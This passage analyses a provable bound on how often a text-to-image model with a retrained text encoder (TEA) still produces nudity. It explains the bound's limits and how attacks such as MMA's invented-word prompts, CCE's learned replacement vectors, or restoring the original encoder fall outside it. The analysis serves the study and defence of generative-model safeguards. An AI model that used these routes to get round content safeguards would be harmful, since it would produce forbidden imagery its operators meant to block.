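d = 2 × largest value of |share of harmless embeddings flagged − share of forbidden embeddings flagged|

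The maximum is over a chosen set of classifiers. If the best of them flags 53% of forbidden embeddings and 50% of harmless ones, d/2 is 3 percentage points. Then, if harmless prompts never lead to nudity, forbidden prompts do so at most 3% of the time.

The proof relies on TEA changing only the text encoder. For any embedding z, the unchanged image network has a fixed chance h(z) of producing nudity. The rule "flag z if h(z) is above some threshold" is a classifier, so the shares it flags in the two groups can differ by at most d/2. Averaging each group's share over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives that group's average h(z), which is its risk, so the two risks can also differ by at most d/2.

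The bound holds for any change to the text encoder and doesn't include training time. A 5-second run and a 15-hour run would have the same guarantee if they led to the same d and the same risk on harmless prompts. Longer training improves the guarantee only if it lowers one of those two numbers.

Measuring d is difficult because the set of classifiers has to include the rules based on h(z), which are as complex as the image network. Farashah and colleagues estimated d with a much simpler linear classifier. They found that TEA made the two groups harder to separate at every layer of the encoder, more so than DES. But a more powerful classifier might still separate them, so the estimate can't show that d is small. The filtering theorem describes an extreme case, in which every fast classifier fails to separate the prompts and the model still produces harmful output for one group.

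Even if d were known and the average risk were at most 1%, a group of prompts that makes up 1% of the assumed distribution could still succeed every time. The bound doesn't apply to prompts outside the distribution. TEA trained on 50 forbidden prompts written by a language model, while MMA uses strings of invented words. TEA's low attack success rate on MMA is therefore an experimental result that the bound doesn't guarantee.

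The same applies to the CCE attack, which replaces a word's usual vector in the text encoder with a learned one. The retrained encoder still processes that vector, but the input matches no written prompt, so it lies outside the assumed distribution. The bound also covers only embeddings that the retrained encoder produces, so it doesn't apply if an attacker restores the original encoder. Because TEA leaves the image network unchanged, any embedding that produced nudity before the defence still does afterwards.
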